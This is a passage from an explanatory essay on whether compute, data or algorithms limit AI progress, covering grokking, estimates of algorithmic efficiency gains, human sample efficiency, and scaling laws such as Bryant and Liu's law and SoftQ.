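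Grokking therefore gives developers little reason to expect that training much longer on the same text will overcome a shortage of text. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments on repeated text, only a few models improved again after getting worse. Nanda and colleagues' network needed about 10,000 passes over its data, and repeating a whole text collection that often would take 10,000 times the compute of a single pass. Even *Agentic Large Language Models*, which connects grokking with the shortage of text, recommends more efficient networks, more compute when answering, and synthetic data.

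## The case that algorithms are the limit

People who think algorithms are the limit make one of two claims. The weak claim is that better methods would get more capability from the same compute and data. The strong claim is that present methods can't reach general AI at any scale. Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, and the debate is over how fast methods improve and what the improvements consist of. The strong claim is much harder to test. A long plateau would support it, but continued progress can't refute it, because a method can improve for years and still stop short of general AI.

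### Whether present methods can reach general AI

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the strong claim for years. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, so a system that learns by predicting words can't foresee the results of its actions well enough to plan. He wants AI systems to learn from video instead, by predicting in abstract terms what will happen next. He has also argued that a model that writes one token at a time drifts into error. If each token has a probability ε of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand and the answer is 14,000 tokens long, the probability that it is right is less than one in a million.

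The argument about drift has held up badly. Khatri and colleagues trained models that wrote answers of about that length, and their best recipe approached 61 per cent on mathematics problems. Either fatal errors are far rarer than one in a thousand tokens or models correct many of their mistakes. METR's tests also count against the argument, because models completed hours-long software tasks that involve long chains of steps.

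These results have less bearing on the physical world. Gwern Branwen argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that training on robotics data hasn't helped models with other tasks, whereas models trained on text have helped robotics greatly. That weakens the case that physical experience is what models lack, though robots still can't do most of what people do with their hands.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that the years of scaling were giving way to a new age of research, because models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has less general talent than one who practised for 100. The best reply from 2026 is that scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising at about the same pace until at least September, even though developers still build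 reasoning models by pretraining and reinforcement learning. However, Sutskever had expected present methods to keep improving for a while before they stopped. Cheng and colleagues' finding that training on mathematics can lower a model's scores outside mathematics also fits his claim that models generalise poorly.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to build AI agents that could work like employees. The agents available then couldn't use computers reliably, handled images and other kinds of input poorly, and didn't keep learning from experience after training. Some of these weaknesses have improved quickly. By OpenAI's estimate, its agents completed research tasks of four to eight hours nearly three times as often in October 2026 as in March. That is progress in completing tasks, but it doesn't show that a model can learn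 a job over months as a new employee does.

A system might be useful, or even count as general AI, without all the missing abilities. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects scaling today's designs from about ten trillion parameters towards a quadrillion to produce general AI. The commenter thinks that, without a further breakthrough, this AI would learn deep skills slowly and wouldn't lead quickly to superintelligence. Part of the dispute over the strong claim is therefore about how well a system has to learn before people call it general.

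### How researchers measure software progress

Software progress is a fall in the compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Researchers use it to define effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods that need a tenth of the compute that last year's methods needed for the same result. Relative to last year's methods, the model's effective compute is 10^27 FLOP.

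Anson Ho reviewed the evidence on the rate of progress in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Researchers have mostly estimated this rate in two ways. One is to measure how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell over time. The other is to fit a formula that relates capability to compute and release date, then estimate how much of the improvement came with time alone. The table gives the main pretraining estimates that Ho lists, by Ho and colleagues in 2024 and 2025, by Scher, and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, though the ranges are not all of the same kind.

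| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2–200× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | 10× | 2–400× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× |

Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so effective compute would grow about 50-fold a year, or between 10-fold and 250-fold across his range.

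He stresses that these numbers are fragile. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and models reach the top scores on benchmarks too soon for the benchmarks to cover long periods, so each estimate rests on few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend gives a yearly efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

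Estimates of algorithmic progress based on formulas can also be wrong. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill showed that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. There is too little public data on post-training compute to measure progress in post-training. Developers train models to do well on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other tasks. Ho still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, because quite different methods agree on it. A simple comparison supports this too. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

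### Gains that grow with compute

A gain of ten times a year is hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, which at that rate would mean about a millionfold improvement.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain. They removed well-known innovations from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the innovations together gave only a 7.9-fold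 improvement because their effects partly overlapped.

The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16. An earlier version of the paper, which Ho cites, gave 6.3 and 26.

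The gap widens because the two kinds of network follow scaling laws with different exponents. The reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for transformers and as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in an LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the transformer's efficiency advantage by about 1.9 (10^(1 − 0.067/0.093)). But the loss of a transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 fell as C^(−0.089), almost the same rate as a modern one's, so those improvements save about the same fraction of compute at every scale.

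Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the results give the following gains over an LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Better split between parameters and text | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The second row shows the move from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice. Developers simply stopped building models too large for their data, but this counts as algorithmic progress even though they didn't invent a new kind of network.

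The total is very uncertain because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude in compute. Even with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter would move the total to 485 or about 36,000. Ho extended the earlier version's curves to 10^23 FLOP and got more than 20,000. He also warns that the relationship between gains and scale could change at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues add that better-tuned LSTMs might have done better, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the gap was already growing within the range they tested.

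If most of the gain from an invention appears only as compute grows, measured software progress can rise steadily without steady invention. Developers could have adopted the transformer once and then gained more from it with each larger training run. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

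This makes it hard to separate a limit on algorithms from a limit on compute. If compute stopped growing, measured software progress would slow too, even if researchers were as inventive as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which, once algorithms reach the level that the available training compute can exploit, further improvements add no capability until the developer has more compute.

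### Better data counted as better algorithms

Researchers usually measure software progress as the improvement that compute can't explain, so the measure also includes gains from better training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of this progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference mostly to data. Meta trained Llama 2 largely on ordinary web pages, so it may well be better at recalling obscure forum posts, which benchmarks don't test. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions that resemble the benchmarks.

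Millidge describes this as an argument from experience, without detailed evidence. Ho finds it partly persuasive. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the larger model's training compute. The 3 per cent leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so it overstates the reduction. Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

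Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind and found that, from 2019 to 2025, improvements in data gave a 12.0-fold gain (1.51 a year) and improvements in model design a 3.7-fold gain (1.24 a year). Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold (1.57 a year), less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two. Even so, adding the separate effects of data and design explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores, so Patel and Han judged the two kinds of improvement mostly independent.

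The two studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether algorithms or data mattered more. Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested every network on the same text collection, so their experiments couldn't detect a benefit from better text. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiments left out the gain from adopting the transformer, the largest algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han's result also depends on their tests, which were mostly multiple choice. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, scored lower on these tests than models trained on the older web text. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently.

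Ho notes that capability rose during the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale do. But if better data is the main source of software progress, a shortage of good data will look like a slowdown in algorithms.

Millidge also draws a conclusion closer to the strong claim. Companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write out examples of their reasoning, and build copies of websites for agents to practise on. He compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules. He thinks that if models need such help with every skill, they lack the ability to learn that a general AI would have. This made him expect general AI somewhat later. He also saw signs in 2025 that real algorithmic changes, including reinforcement learning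 and new ways of updating a model's parameters, were starting to contribute more.

### Compute for research

Finding better algorithms takes compute as well. OpenAI's Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the opposite could also happen: a method could do worse in small experiments but better in large ones, so researchers with little compute would reject it. Ho gives the example of reasoning training, which would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

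This matters for the software intelligence explosion that Davidson considers. Economists describe the feedback with a number r, defined so that doubling all the research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above one, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Ho reports that some published estimates of r are above one and others below. Many of them assumed software progress of 3 times a year, so his faster estimate would raise r. But they also credited researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting that lowers r. He can't tell which effect is larger, but he now thinks such an explosion less likely than he did before he studied it, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year at about 15 per cent.

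Improvements in data may be easier to automate. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI systems could test different training datasets by trial and error, much as people have done. Finding the far more data-efficient algorithm that Forethought hopes for is harder to automate, because its benefits might appear only in expensive experiments.

### How people learn from so little

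The best evidence that much better algorithms are possible is that people learn from far less data than AI models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, about 50,000 to a million times as many.

A larger model learns more from each token, but Patel uses the 2022 formula to argue that size alone can't close the gap. When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the size term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is far smaller than the gap. The calculation assumes that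 the formula holds for models much larger than anyone has trained.

Another reply is that the comparison leaves out most of what people learn from. People also see, hear and touch things, and *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's total sensory input may equal or exceed a leading model's training data. Patel's estimate is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. He and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who comments on the essay, point out that people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else. Sensory data on that scale therefore can't be essential to general intelligence.

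A stronger reply is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. The essay cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues with a simple video game. People usually finished it in under two minutes, because they guessed that ladders were for climbing and spikes were dangerous. When the researchers disguised the objects, people took over 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. A network that starts with no prior knowledge has to learn what people already know before they play. But the experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge came from evolution and how much from childhood.

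Patel doubts that evolution could have supplied a trained network. He puts the human genome at about 3 gigabytes, only 1 or 2 per cent of which codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that each person learns the rest in a lifetime. If so, the appeal to evolution partly supports the case that algorithms are the limit, because much of what evolution passed on would be a better learning algorithm, which AI researchers could in principle discover too.

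A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after many years of experience of the world. Byrnes says a fair test would give any known general algorithm the equivalent of 18 years with videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours of driving practice. He says no existing algorithm could learn to drive that way. The essay agrees that some ideas are still missing, but gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing design could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of the computers in current Teslas.

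Matching human efficiency might also take more compute. The essay argues that most of the likely explanations for that efficiency, such as larger networks and practising in imagination, would increase the compute needed to train and run models. Byrnes guesses instead that the right algorithm could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that something fundamental is missing, but concludes that general AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to find the missing piece.

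A model may not need to learn as efficiently as people do to be very valuable. As Patel points out, a company can use an absurd amount of data to teach a model accounting and recover the cost over billions of uses. The inefficiency matters more for jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, and he doubts training can cover those problems in advance.

### Branwen's conjecture about oversized models

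Branwen suggests that the missing algorithm may be a different way to train ordinary networks. He thinks today's models memorise so much that they learn shortcuts instead of the rules behind the data. Human brains are far larger networks, with roughly 100 trillion connections, yet people remember little of what they read. He therefore proposes training a model of 10 to 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million words of varied, carefully filtered text. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, would repeatedly rise very high and fall again. He expects the high phases to push the network out of solutions based on memorisation, as in grokking, until it reaches one that generalises.

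Branwen calls this conjecture speculative and reports no experiments. He says there is almost no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters or on such schedules in large models. Compute wouldn't rule it out. By C ≈ 6NT, training a 100-trillion-parameter model for one pass over 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The estimated training compute of Grok 4 would be enough for roughly 6,000 passes.

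Existing scaling laws give little reason to expect Branwen's idea to work. Under the 2022 formula, no model that reads 130 million tokens once could get its loss below about 3.9, twice Chinchilla's. Kim and colleagues found that larger models and ensembles keep improving on small datasets with strong regularisation, which Branwen cites as consistent with his idea. But their gains were equivalent to having two to four times as much data, not thousands of times as much. Experiments on grokking also suggest that more training doesn't help below a critical data size, and nobody knows what that size is for the skills he has in mind.

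Branwen suggests testing the idea on arithmetic first. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems and check whether his schedule makes the error on them fall with a steeper exponent than ordinary training does. He warns that models trained on his schedule might do worse on average for a long time before they overtake ordinary ones. A short experiment could therefore miss the effect, and even a long run of poor results wouldn't clearly disprove the idea.

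## Can one scaling law contain all three limits?

One formula can describe how shortages of compute and unique text raise a model's loss, as long as developers keep the same training method. No published law predicts the effect of a better method. Bryant and Liu's law is the most complete so far. It separates unique text from repeated text and accounts for overfitting, but it represents algorithms only as constants, which researchers have to measure again whenever the method changes.

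### The law of Bryant and Liu

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

As before, L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of processed tokens and U the number of unique tokens. The quantity h is the sum of three terms, each representing a way training can fall short. The first term, a/N^α, is large when the model is too small. The second, b/T^β, is large when training is too short, and repeated tokens reduce it as much as new ones. The third, c·N^γ/U^δ, measures overfitting, which increases as the model grows and decreases as the developer adds unique text. Compute again has no term of its own, but it limits the product of N and T.

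When h is zero, the loss is E. As h grows, the loss rises towards L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, L₀ is ln 50,257, or about 10.82. The 2022 formula has no such ceiling, so its predicted loss goes to infinity as the size of the model or the training text shrinks towards zero.

For well-trained models, h is small, so h/(1 + h) is close to h and the ceiling has little effect. If training also makes only one pass over the text and overfitting is negligible, the law reduces to the 2022 formula, with A = (L₀ − E)a and B = (L₀ − E)b.

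The overfitting term doesn't contain T, whereas Lovelace and colleagues' penalty grows with every extra pass. This is because Bryant and Liu define L as the lowest loss on held-out examples at any point in a run. A developer can save the model at that point and ignore any later rise in loss. But in three of their four experiments, Bryant and Liu recorded only the loss at the end of each run.

### Tests on larger runs

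Bryant and Liu tested the law on nine sets of training runs. They produced four themselves, on handwritten digits, photographs, a physics simulation and simple children's stories, and took five from published studies of language models. For each set, they held out the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute, fitted the law to the rest and used it to predict the held-out results. They then did the same for the runs with the largest amounts of unique data. They also tested five rival laws this way, including the 2022 formula and the 2023 law of Muennighoff and colleagues.

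The new law had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In those 16, the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. The law has eight fitted constants and the 2022 formula has five, but extra constants don't automatically reduce error on runs left out of the fit.

One of the two comparisons in which Bryant and Liu's law was less accurate matters more than the overall score suggests, because they designed the law to predict the effect of more compute on repeated text. On the children's stories, where some models were trained on the same text thousands of times, its typical error for the runs with the most compute was about 18 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the 2023 law. Only two of the nine sets involve language models trained on repeated text, and Bryant and Liu's law was more accurate in three of the four comparisons on those.

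In the other four published sets, the models saw their text only once. T and U are then equal, so a fit can't separate the effect of too little training from that of too little unique text. When Bryant and Liu fitted their law to the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, the "overfitting" term supplied 64 per cent of h for a typical run, although no run repeated its text. They argue that large models can memorise examples they see only once, but accept that such data can't determine the term, which here acts mainly as a second power law in the amount of data.

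### A fixed supply of text

The constants fitted to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues are the most useful for studying a shortage of text, because those runs repeat data. With E = 2.114 and L₀ = 10.825, they give

h = 0.090·(N/450 million)^(−0.391) + 0.011·(T/17.4 billion)^(−0.929) + 0.032·(N/450 million)^0.793·(U/795 million)^(−0.852)

Suppose a developer has one billion unique tokens and can't get more. For each compute budget, the table gives the model size that minimises the loss, with T = C/(6N).

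| Compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Epochs | Size term | Training term | Overfitting term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 72 million | 2.3 | 0.184 | 0.072 | 0.006 | 3.92 |
| 10^19 | 282 million | 5.9 | 0.108 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 3.29 |
| 10^20 | 579 million | 29 | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 3.05 |
| 10^21 | 682 million | 244 | 0.076 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 3.01 |
| No limit | 700 million | No limit | 0.076 | 0 | 0.037 | 3.00 |

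The largest term doesn't identify the binding limit. The size term is the largest in every row, but beyond 700 million parameters, a bigger model raises the overfitting term by more than it lowers the size term. The next table identifies the binding limit by comparing how much the loss falls when the developer doubles one input at a time and chooses the best model size again.

| Compute (FLOP) | Saving from twice the compute | Saving from twice the text |
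| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 0.235 | 0.015 |
| 10^19 | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| 10^20 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| 10^21 | 0.003 | 0.139 |

The same equation covers both a shortage of compute and a shortage of text. At 10^18 FLOP the developer is short of compute, and by 10^20 FLOP text has become the limit. At 10^21 FLOP, doubling the text lowers the loss over 40 times as much as doubling the compute.

The exact figures are much less certain than the pattern. On the highest-compute runs held out from this set, the law's typical error was 6 per cent. At a loss of 3, that is about 0.18, which is larger than most of the savings in the table.

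Bryant and Liu also give a rule for dividing a budget when text has a price. The last dollar spent should lower the loss by the same amount whether it goes to a larger model, longer training or new text. A developer who can follow this rule has no single binding limit, but an input becomes one when the developer can't buy more of it at the going price.

In their illustration, the price of a unique token rises a thousandfold relative to compute, from about what web text costs to about what experts charge. The best amount of text then falls from 120 billion tokens to under 1 billion, the best number of epochs rises from about 3 to 1,250, and text's share of the budget rises from 12 to 86 per cent. They chose the overfitting constants for the illustration, so only the direction of these changes is informative.

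### Why scarce text costs large models more

The 2022 formula adds a term that depends only on model size to one that depends only on data. A shortage of text should therefore raise the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 combinations of model size and unique text, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and from 100 to 400 million tokens. They tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs for each.

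The cost of scarce text grew with model size. Their SoftQ law describes this:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The exponent outside the brackets makes the effect of each input depend on the other. With the fitted constants and with N and U in billions, the law is L = 0.306 + (39.3·N^(−0.796) + 92.4·U^(−0.697))^0.179. It gives these losses:

| Parameters | 100 million tokens | 400 million tokens | Cost of having less text |
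| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 million | 3.60 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| 257 million | 3.43 | 3.07 | 0.36 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.34 | 2.90 | 0.44 |

The 2022 formula, refitted to the same runs, gives a penalty of 0.35 for every size. Its typical error was 0.027, compared with 0.008 for SoftQ, which has the same number of constants. Xu and colleagues also fitted four laws to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the runs with 400 million. SoftQ did best, and the additive formula's error was five times as large, even over this short extrapolation. SoftQ also did best when they fitted all four laws to the separate runs of Kim and colleagues.

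The constants are less reliable than the fit. E was 0.31 on the full set of runs, nearly zero when the 400-million-token runs were left out, and 2.44 on the runs of Kim and colleagues, although both groups used text from the same collection. If E measured how unpredictable that text is, it wouldn't vary this much. The losses of small models are too far above the floor to determine its value.

In Bryant and Liu's law too, the loss added by scarce text grows with model size, because N appears in the overfitting term. Neither law is therefore purely additive, but their predictions differ for very large models. As the model grows, the loss keeps falling towards a floor under SoftQ, whereas under Bryant and Liu's law it eventually rises, returning to L₀ for an infinitely large model.

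With 100 million unique tokens, the constants in the worked example imply that the largest useful model has about 133 million parameters. The predicted loss rises from 3.7 at that size to 5.1 at 1.4 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues found instead that the loss fell with each increase in model size, from 3.47 at 141 million parameters to 3.34 at 1.4 billion. Even with ordinary weight decay, it fell from 3.95 at 141 million to 3.82 at 664 million. Only the direction of change is comparable, not the losses, because the two sets of runs used different text.

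Neither group tested the other's law. Kim and colleagues found that the upturn occurs under some training settings and that better regularisation can remove it, at least up to the sizes they tried. A law that covered both cases would need regularisation as a variable. SoftQ also leaves out T, since Xu and colleagues assumed enough compute to choose the best number of epochs for every model, so it can't describe a shortage of compute.

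### Where the power laws might come from

If a formula was chosen because it fits the data well, there is little reason to trust it far outside that data. Researchers have proposed several theories to derive the formulas instead. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2024) distinguishes two regimes.

In the variance-limited regime, a network has plenty of data for its size, and the error caused by limited data comes from chance features of the sample. These average out as the sample grows, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/U. In the resolution-limited regime, the network fills in a complicated pattern from scattered examples, and more examples reveal finer detail. If the pattern has d dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples. The exponent is therefore small when d is large, which could explain why the loss of language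 models falls so slowly.

The theory allows a rough check of the overfitting term, which Bryant and Liu describe as the effect of a limited sample. In the variance-limited regime, δ should be 1. The estimate from the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues is 0.85, with a 95 per cent range of 0.69 to 1.61, which is compatible with the theory. The estimate from the children's stories is 0.48, with a range of only 0.46 to 0.51. Many of those models had very little text for their size, so the simple 1/U rule may not apply to them. Bryant and Liu note that theories of this kind don't predict an overfitting term like theirs.

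Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the k-th most common quantum is useful in a share of the text proportional to k^(−(1+α)). The scaling law then follows in three steps:

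1. A model that has learned the first n quanta still loses something wherever the text calls for a rarer one. Adding up those losses gives a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α).
2. If each quantum takes up about the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−α).
3. If a model must see a quantum a certain number of times to learn it, more text brings rarer quanta within reach. In that case n is proportional to U^(1/(1+α)), and the reducible loss is proportional to U^(−α/(1+α)).

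With SoftQ's α of 0.14, learning twice as many quanta takes twice the parameters or about 2.2 times the text. SoftQ joins the last two steps so that the scarcer input sets most of the limit on n, and ρ controls how sharply the limit shifts from one input to the other. This explains why scarce text limits large models more than small ones, which have no room for the rare skills that extra text would teach them.

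The theory has some support. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's internal responses to sort its predictions into groups that might correspond to quanta, and tentatively found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law. A four-constant law derived from the theory had less than half the error of the five-constant 2022 formula on the runs of Xu and colleagues, and about 60 per cent of its error on the runs of Kim and colleagues. SoftQ did even better, but by adding ρ, which the theory doesn't predict. The value of ρ was 0.80 on one set of runs and 1.45 on the other.

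Older results support the theory less well. The theory requires the data exponent to be smaller than the size exponent. The constants Hoffmann and colleagues reported roughly fit, since their size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25 under the theory, and they found 0.28. But in the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the data exponent (0.37) is slightly larger than the size exponent (0.35).

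Michaud and colleagues call the hypothesis a set of "informal conjectures". Their derivation assumes that each prediction depends on at most one quantum, but predicting the next line of a proof may take several skills at once.

### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

Grokking and smooth scaling laws could be compatible if models learn skills one at a time, each suddenly. Michaud illustrates this in a talk also called *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* with a set of artificial tasks. In each task, a network must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions of a binary string is odd or even. It learns each task abruptly, but some tasks are much more common than others, so the jumps come at different times and the average loss falls smoothly. In the interview *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which also covers his work on grokking, he suggests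 that the smooth loss curves of language models may likewise average over many small jumps.

Induction heads are a good example from real language models. These parts of a network let it continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text, and they tend to appear abruptly during training.

The idea also makes sense of the critical data size. Suppose every skill needs a minimum number of different examples, as modular addition does. In a small text collection, only common skills reach the minimum. As the collection grows, rarer skills reach it too, and the average loss gradually falls. Many strict thresholds would then add up to a smooth law in U. Repeating the text wouldn't help with a skill that appears in only three passages, because the model would still have only three different examples. But researchers have measured critical data sizes mainly on small artificial tasks and simple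 classification, so nobody knows whether the skills in ordinary text have such thresholds.

But a smooth average is weak evidence for hidden jumps, since gradual improvement in every skill would produce the same curve. The theory also explains why an improvement might be abrupt but not why it comes so late in grokking, because it doesn't include memorisation or weight decay. A model may acquire a skill suddenly because it has only just seen enough examples of it, without having memorised them first.

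Bryant and Liu's law fits grokking badly when researchers apply it to a single task. It doesn't rule out a late drop in loss altogether. If the training term dominates, E is near zero and T½ is the amount of training at which the loss has halved, the law becomes

L = L₀ / (1 + (T/T½)^β)

This is an S-shaped curve when T is on a logarithmic scale, much like the curve Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. A large β makes the drop steep. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, accuracy on new sums jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, a 1.5-fold increase in training. For the loss to fall from 95 to 5 per cent of L₀ over that stretch, β would have to be about 15. Bryant and Liu's nine fits gave β values between 0.4 and 1.3. With β at 0.93, training would have to grow more than 500-fold for the same fall.

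Bryant and Liu's choice of the lowest loss also hides any rise in loss during training. In grokking, the loss on new examples can rise well above its starting value while the network memorises, but a record of the lowest loss so far would show only a flat line followed by a drop. Bryant and Liu suggest that the same choice may be why they saw no double descent, which their law can't describe.

A more serious problem is that T and U are in separate terms of the law, so the amount of training needed to shrink the training term doesn't depend on how much unique data the developer has. In Kataria's arithmetic experiments, however, doubling the data cut the number of steps by a factor of about four. A law for grokking would need a term in which data and training time interact, and a minimum amount of data below which more training achieves nothing. The quanta theory may reconcile sudden learning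 with smooth laws for language models in general, but the existing formulas don't contain grokking as a special case.

### What the constants hide

The law's constants depend on the network, the data and the training recipe, so a developer who invents a better method has to train new models and fit the law again. The improvement shows up in the new constants but could not have been predicted from the old ones. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, switching from LSTMs to transformers raised an exponent, and a law fitted to LSTMs would not have shown that a better exponent was possible.

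Even the measured size of an improvement depends on which scaling law is used. Xu and colleagues estimated how much unique text their masking method is worth to models trained on 300 million tokens, and they got a different answer from each of four laws fitted to the same runs.

| Law | Text equivalent of the method |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 formula | 1.17× |
| SoftQ | 1.28× |
| Quanta | 1.42× |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1.55× |

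SoftQ predicted the held-out runs best, so its estimate of the gain is the most credible. But all four estimates extrapolate to infinitely large models, and the lowest is less than a third of the highest.

Data coverage isn't a variable either. U counts only the number of tokens, so a billion words of celebrity gossip count the same as a billion words of worked research problems. Bryant and Liu's law predicts the loss only on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. If a developer adds a new kind of text, the held-out examples have to change too, and losses from before and after can't be compared.

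Reinforcement learning has its own S-shaped curves. Joining them to a pretraining law would require a formula for how their ceiling and steepness depend on N, T and U. Shen and colleagues found a simple relationship of this kind in chess, but it covers only the early part of the curve. Another formula would have to predict capability from loss, which is often unreliable even for pretraining alone. The errors in these formulas would combine.

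### Whether such a law explains a slowdown

If the loss of a company's models starts to fall more slowly than its scaling law predicted, researchers can always refit the law's constants to match the new results. Refitting describes the slowdown without explaining it, and if a framework can be refitted to any result, no result can show that it is wrong.

Fixing the constants in advance makes the law much more informative. In the worked example at 10^21 FLOP, it predicts that doubling the compute will barely change the loss and that doubling the text will lower it by about 0.14. A developer can test both predictions. If both hold, the law has explained why extra compute stopped helping, because it correctly predicted what would help instead. If neither holds, the law is wrong for that method or at that scale. Bryant and Liu's held-out tests are a modest version of this. In the test that extrapolated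 furthest, they predicted the results of seven language models that used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of any run in the fit, and their predictions were as accurate as those of a law designed for those runs. Leading companies' models use many thousands of times more compute than that.

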